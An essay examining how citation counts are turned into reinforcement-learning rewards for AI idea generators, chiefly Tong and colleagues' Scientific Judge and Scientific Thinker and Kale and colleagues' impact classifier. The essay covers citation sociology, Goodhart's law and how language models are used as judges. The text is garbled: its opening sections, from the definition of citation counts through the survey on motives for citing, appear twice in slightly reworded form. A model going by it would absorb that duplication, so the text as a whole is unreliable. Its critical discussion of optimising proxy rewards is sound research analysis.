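# Citation counts as a reward signal for scientific idea generators

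## What citations record and how they become a reward

A citation count is the number of later works that list a given paper among their references. Universities, funders and hiring committees have used these counts for several decades as a rough measure of scientific influence. In 2026, machine learning researchers also used them to train idea generators. These are language models, or pipelines built on one, that propose research questions, hypotheses or methods. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used papers from several sciences to train a generator to favor ideas that a second model predicts will be cited more. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did something similar for computer science in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*.

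How sensible it is to use citation counts as a reward depends on what a citation records. Sociologists of science were debating this long before anyone considered training a model on citation counts.

### Why researchers cite

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the older of the two classic accounts of citation. In his account, scientists give away their findings by publishing them and receive recognition from their peers in return. Citing a paper is one way to give that recognition. On this "normative" view, a paper's citation count is the number of times researchers have acknowledged using it, so the count should reflect the paper's influence on later research.

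The rival account, usually called social constructivist, holds that authors cite to persuade readers and reviewers, whether or not the cited work influenced them. A famous paper makes a claim more persuasive than an obscure one does, and *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes citing famous papers for this purpose as a kind of name-dropping.

Studies of citing suggest that few references are purely social, but also that few mark an important influence on the citing paper. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviews 41 such studies published between 2006 and 2018. Milard interviewed French chemists about 1,410 of their references and found only 20 that were purely social, which is evidence against the view that citing is mostly politics. But in computational linguistics, Valenzuela and colleagues labeled only 14.6% of a sample of citations as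 important, meaning that the citing paper used or extended the cited one, and Zhu and colleagues classed only 10.3% of references as influential. Citation counts also include critical citations, and estimates of how common these are vary widely. Lin classed under 3% of some 25,600 citations in Taiwanese humanities and social science as negative, whereas Wang, Villavicencio and Watanabe put 30% of the citations in a small engineering sample under "criticize". Part of that gap is probably due to differences in what each team counted as criticism.

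In the largest direct test of whether citations reflect influence, *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015. They rated how much particular references had influenced their research choices, on a scale from 1 ("very minor", the paper would have been much the same without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). Of the 17,154 ratings, 54% were a 1 or a 2. Authors had found about 40% of the references only after the early stage of the project, when they had already made the main decisions.

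The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues also partly supports the use of citation counts, because citations to famous papers carry more influence each. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence (a 4 or a 5) is 6.2% when the cited paper has one citation, 15.6% when it has 1,000, and 20.6% when it has 10,000. Perfunctory citations therefore do not disproportionately inflate the counts of famous papers. If anything, raw counts understate how much more influential those papers are. But some of this extra influence comes from fame itself. In an experiment within the survey, some respondents saw the citation count of the paper they were rating and others did not. Those who saw a low count thought less of the paper.

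Some researchers also admit to less admirable motives for citing, including habit and flattery. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) surveyed about 200 researchers. Of these, 46% said they cite authors because those authors are popular, 32% thought it important to please a journal's editors by citing the journal, and 11% admitted to copying references from another paper's list. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

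## What citations record and how they become a reward

A citation count is the number of later works that list a given paper among their references. Universities, funders and hiring committees have used these counts for several decades as a rough measure of scientific influence. In 2026 machine learning researchers also used citation counts to train idea generators, which are language models, or pipelines built on one, that propose research questions, hypotheses or methods. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a generator to favor ideas that a second model predicted researchers would cite more. They used papers from several sciences. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, did something similar for computer science.

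How sensible it is to use citation counts as a reward depends on what a citation records. Sociologists of science were debating this long before anyone thought of training models on citations.

### Why researchers cite

In the older of the two classic accounts, by the American sociologist Robert Merton, scientists give away their findings by publishing them and receive recognition from their peers in return. A reference provides part of that recognition. On this "normative" view, a paper's citation count is the number of times someone acknowledged using it, so it should reflect the paper's influence on later research.

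The rival account, usually called social constructivist, holds that authors cite to persuade readers and reviewers, whether or not the cited work influenced their own. Citing a famous paper makes a claim more persuasive than citing an obscure one does, and *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) links citing for persuasion to name-dropping.

Neither account alone fits the evidence. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviews 41 studies of citing published between 2006 and 2018. Milard studied the references of 32 French chemists and found that only 20 out of 1,410 were purely social, which counts against the view that citing is mostly political. But two studies of computational linguistics papers found that few references mattered much to the citing paper. Valenzuela and colleagues labeled 14.6% of a sample of citations as important, meaning that the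 citing paper used or extended the cited one, and Zhu and colleagues put the influential share at 10.3%. Citation counts also include critical citations, and estimates of how common these are vary widely. Lin classed under 3% of some 25,600 citations in Taiwanese humanities and social science as negative, whereas Wang, Villavicencio and Watanabe classed 30% of the citations in a small engineering sample as "criticize". Part of that gap probably comes from what each team counted as criticism.

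In the largest direct test, *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 corresponding authors on papers published in 2015. The authors rated how much particular references had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been much the same without the reference) to 5 (the reference motivated the whole project). Of the 17,154 ratings, 54% were a 1 or a 2. Authors had found about 40% of the references only after the early stage of the project, when they had already made many of the main decisions.

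The same survey offers some evidence in favor of citation counts, because citations to famous papers carry more influence on average. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence (a rating of 4 or 5) is 6.2% when the cited paper has a single citation, 15.6% when it has 1,000, and 20.6% when it has 10,000. So perfunctory citations do not seem to be the reason famous papers have the highest counts, and if anything, raw counts understate how far ahead those papers are in influence. However, some of this extra influence may come from fame itself. In an experiment within the survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents the citation count of the paper they were rating and hid it from others. For papers in the less cited half of their field, respondents who saw the count thought less of the paper.

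Researchers also cite for less flattering reasons. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) surveyed about 200 researchers. Of these, 46% said they cite authors because those authors are popular, 32% thought it important to please a journal's editors by citing the journal, and 11% admitted to copying references from another paper's list. The sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but people seldom falsely admit to flattery.

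### Uptake, quality and truth

Even a perfectly honest reference list would record only uptake, the use that later researchers make of a work. In practice, citations record it imperfectly. People also want quality and truth from research. Quality, as expert assessors usually define it, combines rigor, originality and significance. Truth is whether the claim holds up, and the most convenient evidence for it is replicability, which is whether a repeat of the study with new data finds the same result.

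A paper can have uptake without rigor or a replicable finding. Scott Reuben, an American anesthesiologist, published clinical studies of pain relief after surgery using data he had invented. The papers passed peer review, and other researchers cited them before the journals retracted them. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) includes the case among its examples of papers that are still cited after retraction, by researchers who seem not to know of the retraction. A reader could not tell from the citation counts that Reuben's papers lacked rigor and had no finding to replicate.

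Citation counts can also greatly understate how much a work is used. Economists often use the Nash equilibrium without citing Nash, because the idea has become common knowledge. Bibliometricians, who study publications by counting them, call this obliteration by incorporation.

Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, suggest that citations probably reflect significance best, and doubt that they indicate rigor or originality well. In that case, citations could closely match overall quality only if significance, rigor and originality usually occurred together in the same papers, or if rigor and originality also shaped every decision to cite.

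Traag describes the difficulty more generally. Nobody can observe research quality directly. An indicator is something that quality helps to cause, and it is biased when other things also cause it. Citations have many other causes, such as the field, the year, the journal, the author's reputation and newspaper coverage. Most of these fall under visibility, meaning everything that makes a paper more likely to be noticed regardless of its quality. Field normalization, which divides a paper's citation count by the average for its field and year, accounts for only those two causes.

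### Skewed counts and rank correlation

Citation counts are extremely uneven. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, whose work Traag reviews, divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year. The resulting ratios were roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve with a variance σ² of about 1.3. With that distribution, the median paper receives e^(−σ²/2), or about 0.52, of the average count. About 72% of papers fall below the average, and the top tenth receives around 44% of all citations.

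When a few papers have far more citations than the rest, an ordinary correlation can depend mostly on one or two of them. Researchers therefore often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which considers only the order of the papers. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where d is the difference between a paper's two ranks and n is the number of papers. Suppose five papers have 2, 5, 9, 40 and 3,000 citations, and experts rank them in the same order except that they swap the bottom two and the top two. Four papers are then one rank out of place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the most cited paper had 41 citations instead of 3,000.

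A correlation between citation counts and expert ratings can be converted into how often the more cited of two random papers is also the one experts prefer. If the two measures' ranks come from a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.3 means agreement in about 60% of pairs and 0.7 means about 75%, compared with 50% by chance. Thelwall and colleagues report correlations from an earlier comparison of citation counts with British expert ratings. The strongest was 0.7, in clinical medicine, and the correlation for theology was slightly negative.

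Both groups that trained on citations handled the skew in citation counts by keeping the order of papers and discarding the size of the differences. Tong and colleagues label which of two papers has significantly more citations, and Kale and colleagues sort papers into ordered impact classes within each year. This makes the training labels much steadier, but a paper with clearly more citations than its pair gets the same label as one with a thousand times more.

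### How a count becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores of its own outputs. For each prompt, the generator writes several candidate ideas and a reward function scores each one. The training step then makes ideas like those that scored above the group's average more probable, and ideas like the others less probable. Over many prompts, the generator increasingly produces the kinds of ideas that score well.

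The open question is where the score comes from. For mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code. For chat assistants, companies pay people to choose the better of two answers, then train a reward model, which scores outputs, to imitate those choices. Neither method suits research ideas well, because nobody can verify an idea quickly and the few people qualified to judge one are busy.

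Citations look appealing as a reward signal partly because they are plentiful. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 matched pairs from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, the preprint server. Citations also cost almost nothing, since researchers have already produced them in the course of their own work. By contrast, Teplitskiy and colleagues mention an estimate of €250 million for assessing the quality and impact of a subset of British research without bibliometrics. Timing is another advantage. A panel rating a new proposal can give only a first impression, and a proposal can sound novel while being trivial, whereas citations accumulate later and reflect what researchers went on to do.

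Tong and colleagues add a philosophical argument. They cite Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as the verdict of the scientific community. But a joint verdict is worth more than a single one to the extent that the judges decide independently, and an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues found that citers adjusted their opinion of a paper to its existing citation count, which weakens the analogy. Kale and colleagues make a more modest claim, calling citation impact a "noisy but scalable proxy" for uptake.

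### The chain from idea to reward

The generator's reward depends on several steps, each of which can go wrong. A researcher has an idea, carries out a study and publishes a paper, which other researchers then cite. A reward model learns to predict from text how well cited a paper will be, and its predictions become the scores for the generator's new ideas.

A good idea can fail in practice, and a skilled team with good data can turn a mediocre idea into a landmark study. When citations are the label, the idea gets the credit or blame for the team's skill and the data as well. Ideas that failed and were never published are missing from the training data, so the reward model has no examples of promising proposals that did not work.

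The next influence is the journal that publishes the paper. Traag compared how quickly papers gathered citations as preprints and then, with the idea unchanged, after a journal published them, and concluded that the choice of journal itself changes the count.

A paper's citation count depends on publicity and luck as well as the motives for citing described above. In a study Traag recounts, Phillips and colleagues looked at three months when the *New York Times* was not published but its editors still selected papers to cover. They compared papers that got coverage with those that would have, and concluded that coverage brought 73% more citations. To see the effect of luck, suppose two papers would collect 12 and 10 citations on average over some citation window (the period in which citations count), and that citations arrive at random at those rates. The paper with the lower average will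 still finish ahead about three times in ten. Real citation counts vary more than this because early citations attract others. This variation is a good reason to train only on pairs of papers with a large gap in citations, as Tong and colleagues do, though a large gap does not remove the effect of newspaper coverage.

Reward models that predict citations are trained on published papers, which have results, and then used to score ideas, which don't. Tong and colleagues train theirs on the titles and abstracts of finished papers, and an abstract usually states what the study found. Their generator also writes each new idea as a title and abstract, so the reward model may be responding to confident claims about experiments that nobody has run. Kale and colleagues extract a description of the idea from each paper and pair it with the research goal, which should remove some of the information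 about results. But the citation counts used as labels still depend on those results. If two groups try the same idea and only one gets it to work, their papers will have near-identical descriptions but very different citation counts, and neither a person nor a model could predict from the descriptions which paper was cited more.

It is also unclear what the reward model learns from text. Traag models the rate at which a paper attracts citations as a product of many factors, including author reputation, journal, novelty and rigor. Any of these could produce a high rate, and the citation count alone is not enough to tell which did. A model that predicts counts well may have learned to recognize important questions, popular topics, or the writing style of well-known laboratories.

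The last step turns the prediction into a reward, which makes it subject to Goodhart's law: a measure that people optimize tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. This problem is familiar from research evaluation. Traag describes studies in which scientists let journal impact factors influence which projects they took on, well before there was a paper to submit. Those scientists were also influenced by curiosity, colleagues and professional pride, whereas the generator of Tong and colleagues is guided during reinforcement learning only by the reward and a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. A sharper question and a more fashionable topic receive the same reward if they raise predicted citations equally.

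## How Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker were trained on citations

Tong and colleagues first trained Scientific Judge, which reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which one has more citations. They then trained Scientific Thinker, which reads a single paper and proposes a follow-up study, using the judge's verdicts on those proposals as the reward. They call the procedure Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on the choices of paid raters. They replaced the raters because raters are expensive and because, they argue, individual preferences cannot represent those of a whole community.

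### Citations as a community verdict

Tong and colleagues base their case for trusting citations on scientific taste, which they define as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They deny that taste is just private preference, citing Hume as well as Kant, who described it as a shared sense that involves considering how others might judge. They argue that scientists express this shared judgment over the years through which work they reuse and extend, and that citations record that reuse. They add that taste takes years to acquire and that experts specialize more narrowly as knowledge grows, so a model that learned taste from everyone's citations could make science less dependent on a few people.

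Citation counts don't meet Hume's standard, which comes from qualified judges, because every paper that cites the work counts equally, however little its authors know about the subject. Kant's shared sense doesn't fit very well either, because it concerns how others could judge if they set aside their private biases, while a citation predictor is trained on what they actually did.

There may also be no single taste to learn. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to make 15 choices each between pairs of research proposals. Their tastes differed sharply, and some preferred opposite proposals from the same pair. Fan and colleagues conclude that citations provide only "population-level" supervision, which is useful as a starting point when little is known about a researcher.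 Seven people is a small sample, but citation counts add up everyone's choices and so hide such disagreement. A generator trained on them learns the majority's preferences, even on questions where experts are split.

### Impact without a time limit

Tong and colleagues define the potential impact of a paper p as its expected citations, added up over every year after publication:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

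Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations in the first year, c₂(p) the number in the second, and so on. E is the expected value. Using expected rather than actual citations is sensible because it keeps luck out of the definition.

The sum can be infinite. A paper that gains five citations a year forever has infinite impact, and so does one that gains three. Tong and colleagues handle this by comparing running totals. After N years the first paper is 2N citations ahead, and that lead keeps growing, so it ranks higher. This works for comparing two papers, but not for defining a thinker's ability, which Tong and colleagues take to be the average impact of its ideas. If some of a thinker's ideas have infinite impact, so does the average, and the definition cannot rank two such thinkers. The experiments don't require calculating that average, so the flaw does not affect them.

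A bigger gap between the definition and the training labels is that the labels use the citations papers had received by a particular date. Suppose one paper gets 20 citations a year for three years and then none, while another gets 4 a year indefinitely. The second paper catches up after 15 years and then stays ahead, so it has more impact by the definition. But a label made after two years, when the totals are 40 and 8, would train the judge to prefer the first. The judge's prompt gives the date as December 10, 2025, and the training papers run to the end of 2024, so the newest had about a year to collect citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only late, and suggest modeling how citations develop over time.

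### Building the pairs

The group started with the records of 2.9 million arXiv papers, found citation counts for 2.3 million of them and kept the 2.1 million published through 2024. They then paired papers that were in the same arXiv subcategory, such as computer vision or algebraic geometry, and had similar publication dates. Matching by subcategory is a common way to correct for differences in citation habits between fields, and matching by date prevents the judge from succeeding just by choosing the older paper.

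The researchers kept a pair of papers only if the more cited one led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations passes, because the lead of 8 is 40% of 20, but a pair with 100 and 75 fails, because the lead is only 25%. The 8-citation requirement is the stricter one when the higher count is 26 or less, and the 30% requirement is stricter above that. A paper with seven citations or fewer can therefore appear in the training data only as the less cited paper in a pair.

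This produced SciJudgeBench, a dataset of 720,341 pairs. Physics accounts for 598,426 of them (83%), computer science for 75,530, mathematics for 32,182, and a group including economics, statistics and quantitative biology for 14,203. The judge therefore learned mostly from what physicists cite, although the sample ideas that Tong and colleagues print for the thinker are all about language models.

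### The judge's reward

Tong and colleagues trained versions of the judge from several open language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's answers with one another. For each pair of papers, the model writes eight answers, each of which gives some reasoning and then chooses A or B. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't.

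The training step then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the reasoning in the six right answers somewhat more likely and more strongly discourages the reasoning in the two wrong ones. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct guess based on a silly argument gets the same reward as one based on a good argument.

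The prompt is a direct question about which paper has the higher citation count, with no mention of taste or quality. The developers' descriptions of the downloadable models are correspondingly modest. In the notes to OpenMOSS's models, they say that the 4-billion-parameter *SciJudge-4B-2605* predicts which paper has higher citation impact, and they describe the prediction made by *SciJudge-Qwen3-30B* as a "proxy" for research impact.

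### How well the judge predicts citations

The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that the judge did not see in training. In each pair, one paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. These gaps are wider than in the training data. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the more-cited paper both times. Flipping a coin each time would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

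The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. The best general-purpose model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6% without special training. The gap is 11 pairs in 1,000, about the size of the sampling error on either score. GPT-5.4 was better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), while the judge was better in mathematics (89.7% against 84.8%) and physics (81.2% against 77.4%). The judge's lead was larger in the March version, whose results are still on the project page of Tong and colleagues. There it scored 80.6%, and its closest rival, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.7%. So citation training lets a fairly small open model match a leading commercial one, but the commercial model has learned nearly as much about citations from its general training.

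For older papers, memorization could explain some of this. One test pair includes the paper that introduced Open3D, a software library for three-dimensional data, and the judge's reasoning includes the claim that the library has over 10,000 citations on Google Scholar. The figure may be wrong, but if the judge relies on memorized information about how famous a paper became, it isn't evaluating the abstract.

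Tong and colleagues therefore built a second test from 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. The papers in each pair came out in the same month and share their first two arXiv subcategories. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. The underlying model was released before September 2025, so it could not have seen papers from September to December in its original training. On the 194 pairs from those months, the score rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. This is good evidence that the judge can predict citations from text, at least those a paper collects in its first 7 to 19 months.

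The skill also carries over between fields, though less strongly. A judge trained only on computer science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, compared with 81.2% for the judge trained on all fields. On 160 pairs of biology preprints from bioRxiv, which was not a source of training data, the judge trained on all fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6%. The median citation gap between the preprints in a pair was 134, so these pairs should have been easy.

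### Shared quality or shared attention

Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on two measures other than citations. The first was reviewers' scores for papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5% on 611 pairs. The second was the Altmetric attention score, which adds up mentions of a paper in social media, news, policy documents, patents and blogs. Training raised accuracy from 78.1% to 86.3% on 599 pairs. Tong and colleagues take the results as evidence that AI can learn "a broadly generalizable component of scientific taste".

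One possible explanation is that the measures all partly reflect quality. Good papers impress reviewers, attract readers and collect citations, so a judge trained on any one of these signals would learn something about quality that helps it predict the others. The ICLR result gives this explanation some support, because reviewers score a submission before it receives most of its citations.

The other reading is that the measures all reflect attention. A paper on a fashionable problem may please reviewers who work on it, get discussed online and collect citations from the many people writing similar papers. The Altmetric result fits this reading well, since Tong and colleagues say the score measures attention rather than scientific quality. The sizes of the gains do not favor either reading. Training cut the larger judge's errors by about half on review scores and by 37% on attention scores,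 but cut the 4-billion-parameter judge's errors by about 41% on both.

A useful test would separate the two signals by checking which paper the judge picks when reviewers preferred one and the public noticed the other. Tong and colleagues report no such test, and their ICLR pairs are poorly suited to one. They removed submissions whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, and kept only the top and bottom tenth by rating in each year. The median gap between the paired papers is 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In the example they print, a theoretical paper about graph neural networks, rated 10, beats a paper about building a sentiment dictionary for Amharic, rated 0. Papers that far apart probably differ in quality, topic and polish all at once.

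Reduced position bias can also explain part of the transfer. The test requires the same choice in both orders, so a model can improve a lot just by no longer favoring whichever paper comes first or second. The smallest model scored 1.6% on the ICLR pairs before training, far below chance, and 73.7% afterward. Much of that gain must come from learning to compare two abstracts consistently, which would help with any question about them. In the printed ICLR example, the judge also reasons about which paper the conference would accept, not which would be cited more, so the prompt had apparently changed to suit the test.

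The judge's written reasoning supports the interpretation that it favors papers likely to attract attention. In one pair from 2025, it preferred a report on Kimi k1.5, a large language model, to a machine learning methods paper with formally verified proofs. It called the second paper "rigorous and valuable" but too specialized to attract many readers. In another pair, it chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 partly for its "brand power". Both predictions were correct. Tong and colleagues praise the Kimi choice as tracking "broad community relevance, rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". That preference is appropriate for predicting citations but a poor way to assess rigor. The examples are few, and a model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer, so they show only that the judge can use attention as a reason.

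### Controls for author, institution and topic

The judge might succeed by recognizing work from famous people and places. It never sees author names, but an abstract can reveal the source, for example by naming a company's model. Tong and colleagues checked this with 541 pairs of papers from the same quarter and subcategory. Both papers in each pair were linked to the same computer science professor, using the faculty lists of CSRankings, a ranking of departments. They also tested the judge on 245 pairs on similar topics. To find these, they converted each title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 (vectors pointing in the same direction score 1).

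Training still improved the scores of the 4- and 30-billion-parameter models in both checks, by between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points. So the judge has learned some difference between a professor's well-cited papers and the same professor's less cited ones. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that the judge responds to the content of the research.

However, the controls are less strict than they sound. Two papers can share a professor but have different coauthors, one group at a university and the other at a large company. Papers with a similarity of 0.70 can still differ in how fashionable their particular problem is. More importantly, the controls apply to the test pairs, not the training pairs. They show that the judge has learned something besides author, institution and broad topic, but it may have learned to use those cues as well. Rewarding them doesn't lower its test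 accuracy when both papers have the same cues, but it could matter a great deal once a generator can choose its own topic and wording.

### The thinker's reward

Scientific Thinker was trained on 4,000 highly cited papers published between January and July 2025. For each paper, it reads the title and abstract and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. The model is prompted for an idea with "high academic value and potential impact". The researchers trained two versions, with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters. The reward model for both was the 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge, which scored 77.3% on the main test.

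Nobody knows how many citations an unpublished idea would get, so the thinker's reward comes from a round-robin tournament. The thinker writes several ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

A group of four ideas requires six comparisons. Suppose idea A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D.

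| Idea | Wins | Reward | Reward after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The values in the last column are calculated as in the judge's training, by subtracting the group average of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.37. The thinker therefore learns to write more ideas like A and B. In the actual experiments, each group had eight ideas, which gave 28 comparisons.

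The average reward in a round robin is always 0.5, regardless of the ideas' quality. If the judge ranks them consistently, four useless ideas get the same spread of rewards as four brilliant ones, so the thinker's rewards don't reflect whether the whole group is poor. Each comparison counts as a plain win or loss, so an idea gets the same reward for winning narrowly as for winning by a wide margin. The judge can also contradict itself, for example by preferring idea B to C, C to D and D to B. If a fourth idea, A, beat all three, B, C and D would each get 0.33.

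The tournament has an advantage over scoring each idea out of ten, which is difficult without an agreed scale. Tong and colleagues reasonably argue that comparing two ideas is easier, and the judge was trained on comparisons. But two ideas for following up the same paper are likely to be much closer to each other than the published papers in the judge's training pairs, whose citation counts differed by at least 30%.

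### Most of the gain came without citation training

To test the thinker, Tong and colleagues gave it and its base policy, the model it started from, 200 papers from the same months as the training papers. Each model proposed an idea for each paper, and three large models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea was better. If training had made no difference, the thinker would have won about half the time. The 30-billion-parameter thinker won 81.5% of the comparisons, and the smaller one won 76.5%. On 200 papers from August to December 2025, after the period covered by the training papers, they won 83.0% and 76.0%.

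In a comparison more informative than any of these numbers, the group trained the thinker again with the same tournament, but replaced the judge with the model from which they had built that judge, which had not been trained on citation pairs. The resulting 30-billion-parameter thinker beat the base policy in 73.0% of contests.

From a baseline of 50%, training with the untrained reward model raised the win rate by 23 points, and training with the citation judge raised it by 31.5, so about 73% of the improvement required no citation data. In the later months, the untrained reward model produced a win rate of 70.5% and the citation judge 83.0%, which puts that share at about 62%. The extra gain from citations is probably real, since the 8.5-point difference on 200 contests is around two standard errors and the 12.5-point difference is around three. But it is modest compared with the gain from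 a tournament with an ordinary small language model.

This is surprising because the untrained model predicts citations badly, scoring 58.1% on the main test against 77.3% for the judge built from it. The win rates fit two possible explanations. Even a weak ability to recognize good papers may be enough to improve the ideas, or the ordinary reward model and the three voting models may favor the same style of abstract, which the thinker learned to write.

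### Language models as the only judges

The win rates are the paper's main evidence that the thinker proposes ideas with higher potential impact. They come from three language models, which were prompted to pick the paper with the higher citation count, supposing both came out at the same time, rather than the one with higher potential impact. The reward model received the same prompt during training. Because the three judges are different models from the reward model, the win rates can detect overfitting to the quirks of that one small model, but not a mistake that language models have in common.

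Tong and colleagues checked the panel on SciJudgeBench's pairs of published papers, and its majority vote picked the more cited paper 84.4% of the time. The panel is therefore good at predicting citations for finished papers, though its members may remember some of them. This doesn't show that it can rank two proposals that have no results yet. The test pairs also have wide citation gaps, which makes them easier to rank than two ideas about the same paper.

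In a separate comparison, the 30-billion-parameter thinker competed against the three models on the judging panel. It won 61.0% of contests against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro, for an average of 54.2%, compared with 30.3% for the base policy. Each panel model therefore voted on contests involving its own ideas. If models tend to favor their own writing, these figures understate the thinker's performance, but Tong and colleagues do not measure any such bias.

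Nobody carried out the ideas, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest implementing some of them in future. Fan and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, note that language models' overall judgments do not always predict the quality of the completed research, and that the models are particularly limited at assessing novelty. A convincing test would have researchers carry out a random sample of ideas from Scientific Thinker and from the base policy, without knowing which model proposed which. Even a few dozen studies would be expensive, which is presumably why the evaluation covers only abstracts.

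### What the ideas look like

Tong and colleagues print three contests, and Scientific Thinker won each one unanimously. Because the researchers chose these examples, they are weak evidence about the typical idea, but they make it easier to see what the voting models reward.

In one example, the starting paper argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly strengthens what a language model already knows and narrows the range of solutions it tries. The base policy proposed making the model's solutions more varied before this training. The thinker proposed a bonus during training for unusual solutions, guided by the model's own uncertainty, and named the method UG-VR. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the thinker's idea as more elegant and "better-branded". GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 judged that it would be easier for other researchers to adopt.

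Ease of adoption is a virtue in a method and a sensible reason to expect citations. However, both abstracts report successful experiments that never took place. The thinker's abstract also claims that UG-VR lowers the entropy of the model's answers (they vary less) while widening the range of correct solutions. These claims may be compatible, since different solutions can lead to the same answer, but a human reviewer would want that explained, and the printed summaries of the three verdicts don't mention it.

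Another contest started from a paper on financial reasoning. The base policy proposed a model that detects missing information in financial documents and requests it. The thinker proposed MarketFlow, which keeps adjusting its own reward function during live trading. All three voters mentioned how current the topic was: Gemini 3 Pro praised its "trending, scalable methodologies", GLM-5 its fit with research trends, and GPT-5.2 the high interest in the problem. MarketFlow would need correct answers to know which way to adjust the reward, but the abstract leaves out where those answers would come from while the market is moving.

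## Two more idea generators guided by citations

Kale and colleagues at TCS Research in India designed their generator partly in response to Tong and colleagues. They argue that a judge trained on pairs of abstracts about different problems may learn surface cues, such as which topic is popular or how results are worded. They therefore give the generator a research goal and score only how it proposes to reach that goal. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, used a simpler method. They trained a model to predict citations and used it to choose among the ideas of an unmodified generator.

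### Goals, ideas and citations per year

Kale and colleagues sampled 100,000 papers from about a million open-access computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each paper in full and wrote two paragraphs about it. One states the research goal, such as detecting cracks in photographs of roads despite shadows and low contrast. The other describes the idea, meaning the method and how it works step by step. The researchers instructed the model to leave out results, benchmark scores and any claim to beat earlier work.

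Each paper's label comes from its citation count on March 10, 2026, divided by its age in years. Up to 0.32 citations a year is "very low", up to 5 is "low", 5 to under 15 is "medium", 15 to under 40 is "high", and 40 or more is "very high".

Dividing by age gives newer papers a fairer chance, but it treats citations as if they arrived evenly. A paper that collected 300 citations in its first five years and none afterward would count as "very high" at age five (60 a year) but only "high" at age 14 (about 21 a year). The cut-offs are also the same in every branch of computer science, so a theory paper needs as many citations a year as a paper on image recognition to reach the same class.

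Kale and colleagues trained the reward model on half of the sample and the generator on the other half, so that the generator could not earn rewards for reproducing papers the reward model had memorized.

### Predicting the class

The reward model is Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a final layer that predicts ordered classes using a method called CORN. CORN breaks the prediction into a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the paper is above very low, the second is whether a paper above very low is also above low, and so on up to very high. Suppose the probabilities of a yes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying them in turn gives a 90% chance that the paper is above very low, 72% that it is above low, 36% that it is above medium and 11% that it is very high. The prediction is medium, because low is the highest class that the paper has more than a 50% chance of exceeding.

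On 7,496 papers outside its training set, the reward model chose the right class 48.0% of the time. The classes are roughly equal in size, so guessing would score about 20%. The model was within one class of the right answer 90.6% of the time, and its Spearman correlation with the true classes was 0.756. GPT-5, without special training, had an accuracy of 27.7% and a correlation of 0.402.

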